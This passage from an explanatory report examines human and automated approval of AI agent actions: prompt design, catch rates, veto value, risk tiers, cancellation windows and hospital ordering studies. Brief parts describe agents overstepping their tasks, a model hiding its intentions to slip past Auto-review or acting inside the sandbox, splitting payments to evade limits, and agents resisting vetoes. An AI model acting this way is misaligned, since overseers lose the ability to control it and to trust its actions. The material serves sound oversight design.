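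A person who has never heard of `sed` can judge the second version. This advantage is greater when the command itself shows less of what it will do. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. If that code deletes a folder, a reviewer can't tell from the command, however carefully they read it.

To write the second kind of prompt, the software has to know the action's effect before it becomes final. It can find this out with the staging methods that Cordon uses, by running the command on a shadow copy and listing what changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that works this way. It holds the agent's changes until the end of the session, when the user sees a list of files added, altered, deleted or renamed, and then commits or discards the changes. In one demonstration, the list for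 a malicious script has three entries, including a new key that would let an attacker log in to the user's computer.

This also replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Zhong and colleagues ran 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and found that agents succeeded as often as before, at 99%, while interrupting the user less. In 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so it would be left to a person reading the list to catch them.

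Some effects, such as an agent reading a secret key, cannot be undone, so YoloFS pauses and prompts the user when the agent attempts them instead of waiting until the end of the session. The prompt names the file and the operation, for example reading the user's private login key, and is the same whichever command attempted it.

Reviewers also need to know whether they can undo an action. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues were much more relaxed about deleting something they could restore, and the researchers recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. If the office agent's prompt reads "Delete 12,000 customer records; restorable for 30 days", it requires less care from the reviewer than if it ends in "cannot be restored".

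More information does not always help reviewers. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or its length. A useful prompt puts the unusual part first. For the £4,800 invoice, this is the supplier's new account number, shown next to the old one. The purpose of the payment and the agent's reasoning can go underneath.

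Wu and colleagues' survey gives some indirect support for giving reviewers something concrete to compare. Developers who inspected *diffs* (line-by-line lists of what changed) were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. This does not show that diffs cause more careful approvals, because people who like checking details may both inspect diffs and review actions closely. The obvious experiment would be to test the same harmful action with two versions of the prompt, but none of these studies did so.

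### Three approvals for a $900 million mistake

Banks have long required several people to approve large transfers. In one of the most expensive failures of this arrangement, which involved no AI, Citibank sent nearly $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon on 11 August 2020. It had meant to pay them about $7.8 million in interest. The federal court in New York described what happened in its 2021 judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

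Citibank's loan software could not easily make the payment alone. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal, the sum originally borrowed, to an internal account at the bank. One person entered the transaction, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. Keeping the principal in the bank required filling in three fields on the screen, but all three people believed that one was enough.

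The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked staff whether they wanted to continue, but it did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning was as true of the correct payment as of the mistaken one, and a careful reader would have had no reason to stop. A warning that about $900 million would go to outside lenders would have been hard to miss.

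Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and a court at first ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three people each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one caught it would be 1 − 0.864³, or about 36%. If all three misunderstand a field the same way, the second and third add almost nothing. A firm would get more from a second reviewer who checks something else, such as the total leaving the bank, than from one who looks at the same screen.

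### What nobody has measured

No study here reports how often real users catch real harmful actions. The closest is Anthropic's analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures count only harm that got through, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them. People also choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for risky work.

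Most of the evidence also comes from programmers. An accounts clerk who reviews an agent's payments every day, knows the suppliers and is responsible for the money might do far better or far worse than a paid tester. The simulated payments in *Plan-Then-Execute* and Yan's study come closest to that job, but no participant could lose real money.

A firm could test how well its own reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests mixing wrong but harmless proposals in with the real ones and blocking the planted ones whatever the reviewer decides. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or refuse an action. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states.

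The firm could test the office agent's reviewers by planting invoices with one digit of the account number changed. A handful would be enough to reveal a reviewer who approves everything, but estimating the catch rate reliably takes more. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted invoices, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. If they caught 50 of 100, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. The firm would also need to count how many good payments the same reviewers refused. It would need to keep the planted mistakes rare, because people who expect one in every batch will look harder than usual.

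## Choosing which actions stop for a person

Stopping an action for review always takes a reviewer's time but helps only when the action is bad. Once a firm has estimated how many bad actions its reviewers catch, it can work out which actions are worth stopping.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The paper is about when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch working, but the same calculation gives the value of an approval gate.

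Let *U* be what an action is worth to the person, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Nobody knows *U* beforehand, only how likely each value is. Without a reviewer, the best policy is to allow the action if its average worth, E[*U*], is positive and forbid it otherwise. A perfect reviewer lets the action through only when *U* is positive. The difference between the two is

value of a veto = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

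Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the action could turn out either way.

Suppose a payment is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Without review, it is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. A perfect reviewer removes the loss and raises the average to 9.5, so the reviewer's veto is worth 5. A reviewer who catches 70% of the bad payments and refuses no good ones leaves an average loss of 1.5, so the average is 8.0 and the veto is worth 3.5. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the veto is worth about 0.7, and refusing one good payment in 14 would cancel that gain.

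For an action that the firm would otherwise allow, the net value of a stop is

*cpL* − *f*(1 − *p*)*G* − *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *L* the loss if it is, *G* the gain if it is good, *c* the share of bad actions the reviewer catches, *f* the share of good ones the reviewer refuses, and *k* the cost of asking.

If the chance of a bad payment rises from 5% to 15%, a payment without review is worth −6.5 on average, and the firm would do better to forbid it. A reviewer who catches 70% of bad payments raises the average to 4.0, which makes the payment worth allowing again. A reviewer who catches 13.6% raises it only to −4.5, which is still worse than a ban. A firm should therefore not rely on an approval gate to permit something it would otherwise prohibit, unless it has evidence that the reviewer is good.

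Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a fallible person, whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their formula for human error suits someone who weighs every decision but finds close ones hard, not a reviewer who approves without reading and so misses large harms as easily as small ones.

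*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that, in the same model, an agent has less reason to accept a veto if it is confident about what the person wants and knows that the person makes mistakes. This is another reason to have the runtime enforce the stop.

### When to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for an agent that can estimate its own chance of being right. It should ask if that chance is below

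1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If a check takes £3 of someone's time and a mistake would cost £300, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. This assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If the reviewer catches only some mistakes, asking is worth less and the 99% threshold falls.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded when it chose to hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini switched from asking to acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. When the models had to judge their own accuracy, they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

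Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as asking helped most when the model also reasoned at length. With both, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices about when to ask rose from 65% to 87%. The tests used yes-or-no predictions, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that makes payments. But a firm that changes models could accidentally change how often its agent asks, so the firm itself should set the threshold for asking.

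### How often to check a long task

In a task with many steps, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Checking each step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing most of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem.

They began by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually confirmed whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the start, corrected the first wrong one and waited while the agent redid the rest. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

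*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ<sub>m</sub> *Q*<sub>m</sub> [*D*<sub>m</sub> + *F* + *R*<sub>m</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, and *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right. *Q*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The person then spends time *D*<sub>m</sub> finding it and *F* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *R*<sub>m</sub> redoing steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task, starting from the step in brackets. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

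In one of their examples, the agent has five steps with a 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% chance of success. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. *F* drops out, because someone has to explain each correction whenever the check takes place. Solving the formula with these values gives the following times, not counting the agent's first run. (The paper's own description of the example lists different checkpoints.)

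| When the person checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| After step 5 only | 9.7 |

The check after step 2 is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance that one of the first two steps has gone wrong. The chance that the last three steps all succeed is 65%, so stopping between them isn't worthwhile.

Zhou and colleagues then tested such schedules with 48 people, each of whom used both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. They supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

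Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the run and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in this comparison contained a mistake. Checks would only add time to a run without one, so the average saving in real use would be smaller.

More reliable agents need fewer of these checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

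The model also assumes that the person notices every mistake and that the agent can redo any step. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. And if the office agent's third step is to pay the supplier, a later check can't undo the payment. The schedule therefore suits reversible work between commits. Whether an irreversible step needs its own stop depends on the possible loss, however reliable the agent is.

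### When the reviewer has too much to review

So far, the calculations have assumed that one more request does not affect how well the reviewer handles the others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what would happen if it did. In the simulation, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches at review number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is now the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

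Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents. Software gave each action a risk score, sent actions that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, and let the others run. A low threshold overloaded the reviewer, and a high one let dangerous actions run without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when all went to review |
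|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. A reviewer who tired more slowly might do best by reviewing every action. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and even a fresh human reviewer makes mistakes. The table shows that extra review *can* reduce safety, but its percentages are no guide to staffing. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over long sessions, which supports the direction of the curve but not its shape.

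The simulation is still useful for showing how an unnecessary request affects later reviews. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra review makes every later one two percentage points less reliable, until reliability reaches its minimum. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, one extra review lets through another 0.2 of them on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if the action under review has at least a 20% chance of being dangerous.

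An agent doesn't bear this burden. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical study of several agents sharing one person, an agent with other work to do may do best to ask sooner, because it loses less time while it waits. But asking sooner increases the demand on the person. If five agents in an office share a reviewer, someone has to limit their total requests.

### Rules written in advance

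People can also make some of the decisions beforehand. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, one group did this by writing "allow", "ask" or "never" rules. The table compares that group with the two that wrote no rules.

| | Decided on every action | Model approved some | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
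| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its difference from the first group is statistically reliable, but its difference from the second is less certain. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

Most of the rules were set to "ask", so they left most decisions to the participants. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task required. The task didn't require the assistant to read private data, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required actions. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private data and only ten chose "never".

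Before the task, participants had also said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. When an "ask" rule later prompted them about an unrequested action they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it 24 times out of 56. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds. But if a firm is certain it never wants its agent to take an action, it should block that action rather than rely on someone to refuse it each time.

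The model in the second group sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Even a filter that catches every unrequested action therefore stops only the ones the person rejects, unless the filter can also refuse actions itself.

### Letting software review first

Both Anthropic and OpenAI use automated reviewers that can block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with three tiers. Read-only tools run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier based on a language model.

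The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it checks the action again with longer reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second look cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second look could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

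Blocking an action by mistake does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, the runtime check in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. In manual mode, a person would have had to approve each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so a person had to deal with only three.

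Such a drop in requests would solve much of the capacity problem, but no person sees an action that the software wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests on made-up cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

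A firm can have the software block a flagged action or pass it to a person for approval. If the software flags 89% of harmful actions and a person refuses 60% of those, together they stop about 53%. If the software blocks everything it flags, it stops 89%. The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. A sensible compromise is to block flagged actions by default and let the user override the block only through a separate, deliberate request.

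Automated reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they were told exactly what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which an action counts as authorised only if everything it explicitly targets is on a list of things the task may change. The office agent's task could include a similar list, naming one invoice, one supplier and one set of records.

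### Sorting actions into tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but an operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS also advises a time limit on approval requests, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

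Reversibility is the usual starting point. *Can You Undo It?* sorts actions into five classes by how recoverable they are. Its default gate requires approval for the three least recoverable classes and leaves the other two under the firm's own rules. The tool's name alone does not determine an action's class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which grades email, calendar and file actions for research purposes, can place two calls to the same tool, such as a narrow search and a bulk export, in different tiers.

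A $500,000 transfer is worse than a $500 one even if both are equally hard to reverse, so size matters separately from reversibility. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, distinguishes how bad an action's direct result is from how many people it reaches. Leaked passwords, for example, do more harm if they go to a thousand people instead of one. A limit on size also needs a running total, or an agent could split one large payment into ten small ones to stay under it.

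Novelty is a useful sign that an action should stop for a person, because unfamiliar actions are more likely to be wrong. Yan suggests that after a person repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could offer to send future messages to that recipient without asking, while still asking about new recipients.

The formula for the value of a stop shows how size and novelty work together. Suppose a wrong payment loses the whole amount, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments and refuses no good ones, and each check takes £3 of the reviewer's time. If one in 500 payments to a supplier's usual account is wrong, a check is worthwhile above

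£3 ÷ (0.002 × 0.6) = £2,500

If the account number has changed and one in 20 such payments is wrong, the limit falls to £100. (All these figures are invented.) A single limit for every payment would either waste the reviewer's time on payments to familiar accounts or let through too many payments with changed account numbers.

For the office agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | What decides the tier | Control |
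|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | It only reads | Runs at once |
| Move old records to an archive | Reversible | Runs at once, with a notice to the reviewer |
| Pay £200 to a supplier's usual account | Small and familiar | Cancellation window |
| Pay £4,800 to a supplier's new account | Large and unfamiliar | Approval gate |
| Permanently delete 12,000 records | Large and irreversible | Approval gate |
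| Give another agent a password | Could open a way around the other controls | Approval by whoever manages the controls |

The last row follows *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which treats creating other agents and granting them credentials as a separate class because these actions amplify what an agent can do. The paper also warns that several agents together may be able to do something none could do alone, so a firm has to test the combination as well.

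### Harmful actions that look routine

Tiers depend on what the software can observe about an action. If a harmful action has the same type, size and recipient as harmless ones, it ends up in the same tier and runs whenever they would. Reviewers have a similar difficulty. In Yan's study, 98 of the 109 people who saw a prompt to call the airport approved the call, which the user had never asked for but which looked like something a helpful assistant would do.

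Sometimes whether an action is safe depends on a fact outside the action itself. A command that uploads code to the team's private store, which is routine, can look the same as one that leaks it to a public store. Anthropic's automated check now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. For a payment, the equivalent is to compare the account number with earlier invoices or phone the supplier on a number already on file.

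Such checks detect only differences that somebody thought to look for. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks its actions.

A firm can also send a random sample of routine actions to a reviewer. If it samples 5% and the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions in the sample, a single harmful action has a 3% chance of being caught. If the same kind of harmful action happens 50 times, the chance of catching at least one instance is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated small fraud or a recurring error by the agent, but it offers almost no protection against one large loss.

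## How long to wait, and what pauses of seconds achieve

A firm that puts small payments to familiar suppliers in a cancellation window must decide how long to keep the window open. A longer wait gives the reviewer more time to notice a bad payment, but delays all the good ones. A simple model illustrates this trade-off, but its numbers are invented, so it is not a basis for choosing a particular wait.

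### A model of the wait

Suppose a share *p* of actions is harmful, and each harmful action loses *L* if it runs. Delay costs *c* for every hour an action waits. However long the wait, the reviewer never notices a share *q* of the harmful actions in time, perhaps because the notices go to an inbox nobody reads or because the actions look normal. The reviewer notices the others at a steady rate of *m* an hour, so the chance of still having missed one of them after *T* hours is e<sup>−*mT*</sup>. The expected cost of an action is then

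*cT* + *pL*[*q* + (1 − *q*)e<sup>−*mT*</sup>]

The first term grows with the wait. The second shrinks, but never below *pLq*. The total is lowest when a little more waiting costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

*T* = ln((1 − *q*)*pLm* ÷ *c*) ÷ *m*

If this comes out negative, the action should run at once.

Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and each harmful action causes a $5,000 loss, so *pL* is $50. Delay costs $0.50 an hour. The reviewer notices a harmful action after two hours on average, a rate of 0.5 an hour.

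| Situation | *q* | *m* | Wait | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer would notice everything eventually | 0 | 0.5 | 7.8 hours (best) | $4.91 |
| The reviewer would never notice 40% of harms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.8 hours (best) | $24.40 |
| The same, with a wait of a full day | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24 hours | $32.00 |
| The same, but the reviewer notices twice as fast | 0.4 | 1 | 4.1 hours (best) | $22.55 |
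| The reviewer would never notice 20% of harms | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.4 hours (best) | $14.69 |

When the reviewer would never notice 40% of harms, those harms account for $20 of the $24.40, and no wait can reduce that part. Extra hours soon cost more than they save. The first hour saves $11.80 on average, while the eighth saves 36 cents and costs 50 cents. Halving the share of harms that the reviewer would never notice saves almost $10 an action. A firm should therefore get the notice to someone who will read it, and show that person what is unusual about the action, before it considers a longer wait.

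The assumption of a steady rate is unrealistic at night and at weekends, when *m* may drop to almost nothing, so it makes sense to count a window in working hours. The model also leaves out changes in circumstances during the wait, which are a reason to keep the wait short.

### How soon people notice an error

Hospital records give some idea of *m*, though for people's orders rather than agents' actions. Doctors order drugs and tests on a computer, and the system logs when someone cancels an order. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the cancellations made within 12 hours of an order came in the first 30 minutes. In *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) review a study in which the median time from ordering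 a drug to voiding the order was 0.38 hours, or about 23 minutes.

In the model, a median of 0.38 hours corresponds to an *m* of about 1.8 an hour. With that rate and a *q* of 0.4, the best wait falls from 6.8 hours to about 2.6. But these records cover only orders that somebody cancelled, so they contain no information about *q*. They also depend on who was checking the orders. In another study in the review, pharmacists voided nearly half of the errors. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how people notice their own errors.

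At 1.8 an hour, a 30-second window would catch only 1.5% of the errors that the reviewer could notice. A pause of seconds therefore helps much only if someone is already looking at the action. "Undo send" features in email rely on this. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses send, which helps a sender who is still looking at the message and sees at once that the attachment is missing. A 30-second hold would do almost nothing for an email that the office agent sends at night.

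### Two studies of wrong-patient orders

The best evidence on short pauses comes from a common slip in hospitals, in which a clinician opens one patient's record and places an order meant for another. To count these slips, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first searched the logs for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled within ten minutes, and placed again for a different patient within the next ten minutes. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders.

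They used this measure to estimate that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. But the measure counts only wrong orders that the clinician corrected within minutes, so it misses those that nobody noticed, which might have reached the patient.

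Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. Compared with a third group that worked as usual, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 16% lower with the click and 40% lower with the typing. The margins of error don't overlap, so the typing group's advantage over the click group is unlikely to be chance.

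Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a forced delay in five emergency departments in New York. Each ordering session began with a screen showing the patient's identity, which the clinician could not confirm until 2.5 seconds had passed. Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its original level.

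Green and colleagues compared the departments before and after the change rather than randomising clinicians. They used inpatient orders over the same months as a comparison, to rule out a general improvement. This addresses the most obvious alternative explanation for the initial fall, but other things in an emergency department can also change over two years.

Clinicians looked at the screen for an average of 4.2 seconds, which added about two minutes to a shift. Because so few orders were wrong, preventing each error still took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or about 1,300 screens. That is worthwhile if the error could kill a patient. For the office agent's £200 payments, a firm would have to compare the same 1.5 hours of a clerk's time with the cost of recovering one misdirected payment.

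### Separating the pause from what came with it

According to The Hospitalist, Green and colleagues' screen combined a 2.5-second delay with the patient's full name, birth date and record number. No group saw the same screen without the delay. Adelman and colleagues tested a click with no forced delay and found about half the effect, which suggests that the delay helped. But the studies took place in different hospitals and had different designs, so the comparison is weak.

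The typing in the randomised trial has the same problem. It made clinicians produce the patient's details instead of glancing at them, but it also took 6.6 seconds, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). The trial shows that the typing and the added time together worked better than a click, but it doesn't show which of them mattered.

Other hospitals changed only the information and interrupted nobody. In a neonatal unit described by Columbia University, staff stopped using temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and included the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, studied a children's hospital system where some records carried a photograph of the patient. The table compares these changes with the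 interruptions. (Most of the studies report odds, but for events this rare a fall in the odds is almost the same as a fall in the rate.)

| Change | Interrupts the clinician | Kind of study | Fall in wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | Yes | Randomised trial | 16% |
| Type initials, gender and age | Yes | Randomised trial | 40% |
| Confirm identity after 2.5 seconds | Yes | Before and after, with comparison group | 30%, and 24.8% after two years |
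| Type initials and year of birth | Yes | Before and after, eight weeks | 35% |
| Distinctive names for newborns | No | Before and after | 36% |
| Photograph in the child's record | No | Observational | 40% |

The changes that took no time did about as well as the best interruptions, though the evidence for them is weaker. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers more than 2.5 million orders, also found significantly fewer errors when the record showed a photograph. But patients with a photograph may differ from those without one in ways the researchers could not adjust for. A firm can copy this at almost no cost by making similar actions look different on the screen. For example, two suppliers called Jackson Ltd are easier to tell apart if the prompt also shows their logos or the date each was last paid.

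The information has to concern the error itself. AHRQ (2022), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, reported on a project that alerted clinicians to drugs that did not match any recorded diagnosis. Clinicians responded by recording more than three times as many diagnoses, but the number of wrong-patient orders did not change significantly.

### A pause with no new information

Gould, Cox and colleagues tested the pause alone in *Now Check Your Input* (2016). They had 33 students copy six-digit numbers from a list that stayed on the screen. After typing a number, one group could confirm it immediately, while the others had to wait three or six seconds. People rarely mistype numbers, so the software secretly altered some of what the students had typed. The students were more likely to check their numbers when they had to wait, and more likely still when the wait was longer.

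Gould and colleagues repeated the experiment online with unsupervised paid workers. Longer waits were less effective because they led the workers to switch to something else. The researchers suggest that people check during a short pause because they have nothing better to do, while a longer pause gives them enough time to make another task worthwhile.

They compare this with a device that British railways introduced after a crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935. Before making certain dangerous changes, a signalman had to wind a handle for a couple of minutes, which gave him plenty of time to think about them, but he could also spend that time chatting with a colleague. A reviewer with a full inbox is more like the online workers than the students, so locking the approve button for a few seconds will probably work better than locking it for thirty.

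Typing can also deter people when it has nothing to do with checking. In *LocknType*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) put an obstacle in front of distracting phone apps for 40 people over three weeks. On average, people gave up on opening the app 12.9% of the time when they only had to press an OK button, 26.5% when they had to copy 10 digits, and 46.2% when they had to copy 30. The digits contained no information about the app, so the nuisance alone was enough to put people off.

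That was what Kim and colleagues wanted, but a firm wants its reviewers to refuse bad actions and approve good ones. An obstacle that is only tedious discourages good and bad actions alike. If reviewers have to type something, it should be the detail most likely to be wrong, and they should have to get it from somewhere other than the prompt. For a payment, the clerk could type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the supplier's file. In the emergency department where clinicians typed initials and a year of birth, the patient's details were still visible behind the prompt, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* suggests that some clinicians may have copied them.

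### When a stop delays something urgent

A wrong-patient order is a slip that the clinician would want to correct, but an order the clinician meant to place is harder to stop. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to stop clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, a dangerous combination. Their alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

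The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians dropped the order 57.2% of the time with the new alert, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the alert seemed so certain to work that denying it to a control group would be wrong. The board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the alert group had not received a drug when they needed it. None were harmed, although the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

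Four patients is a notable number, given that the alert had appeared fewer than 200 times in that group. A dropped order counted as a success in the trial, but some patients need both drugs, so dropping the order was not always the right decision.

The trial also exposes a weakness in the model of the wait, which uses the same *c* for every hour and every action. A delay did little or no harm to most of these patients but could have seriously harmed a few, and an average hides that difference. When some actions are urgent and the software can't tell which, a laborious stop needs a quick way through, such as a phone call to a second person who can release the action, with a record of who used it.

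Harm of this kind seems to be unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It identified Strom's trial as an exception. Another exception was an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery; infections rose after it was introduced. Both alerts led clinicians to give less of a treatment that some patients needed.

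### Ten seconds before a post

The hospital screens appeared before the order was placed, whereas a countdown that starts after the person presses the button is closer to a cancellation window. Wang, Leon and colleagues (2013) tried such a countdown on Facebook in *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*. They had reason to think it would help, because 21% of the people in one of their surveys had regretted a post, often one written in anger or excitement.

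For three weeks, 21 Facebook users ran a browser add-on that left the site unchanged at first and then introduced one of three designs. The timer design delayed each post by ten seconds, during which the user could cancel it, edit it, or click "Post Now" to skip the wait. The second design had the same countdown and also showed a comment on the post's tone. The third had no countdown and showed pictures of people who would be able to see the post.

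The logs showed no statistically significant effect on what people posted, but with so few users, the study could have detected only a very large one. One user averaged over seven fewer posts a day with the timer and stopped posting on sensitive topics, though some of this user's posts were also lost to a technical fault. Another said the timer made them post less, but the logs showed no change. Two used the ten seconds mainly to improve their wording.

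Users of the second design disliked its comments on their tone, which missed sarcasm and context, but some found the time to reconsider more useful than the comments. In the team's later six-week trial with 28 users, however, reminders about the audience prevented some unintended posts without much trouble, while users found the delay both helpful and annoying.

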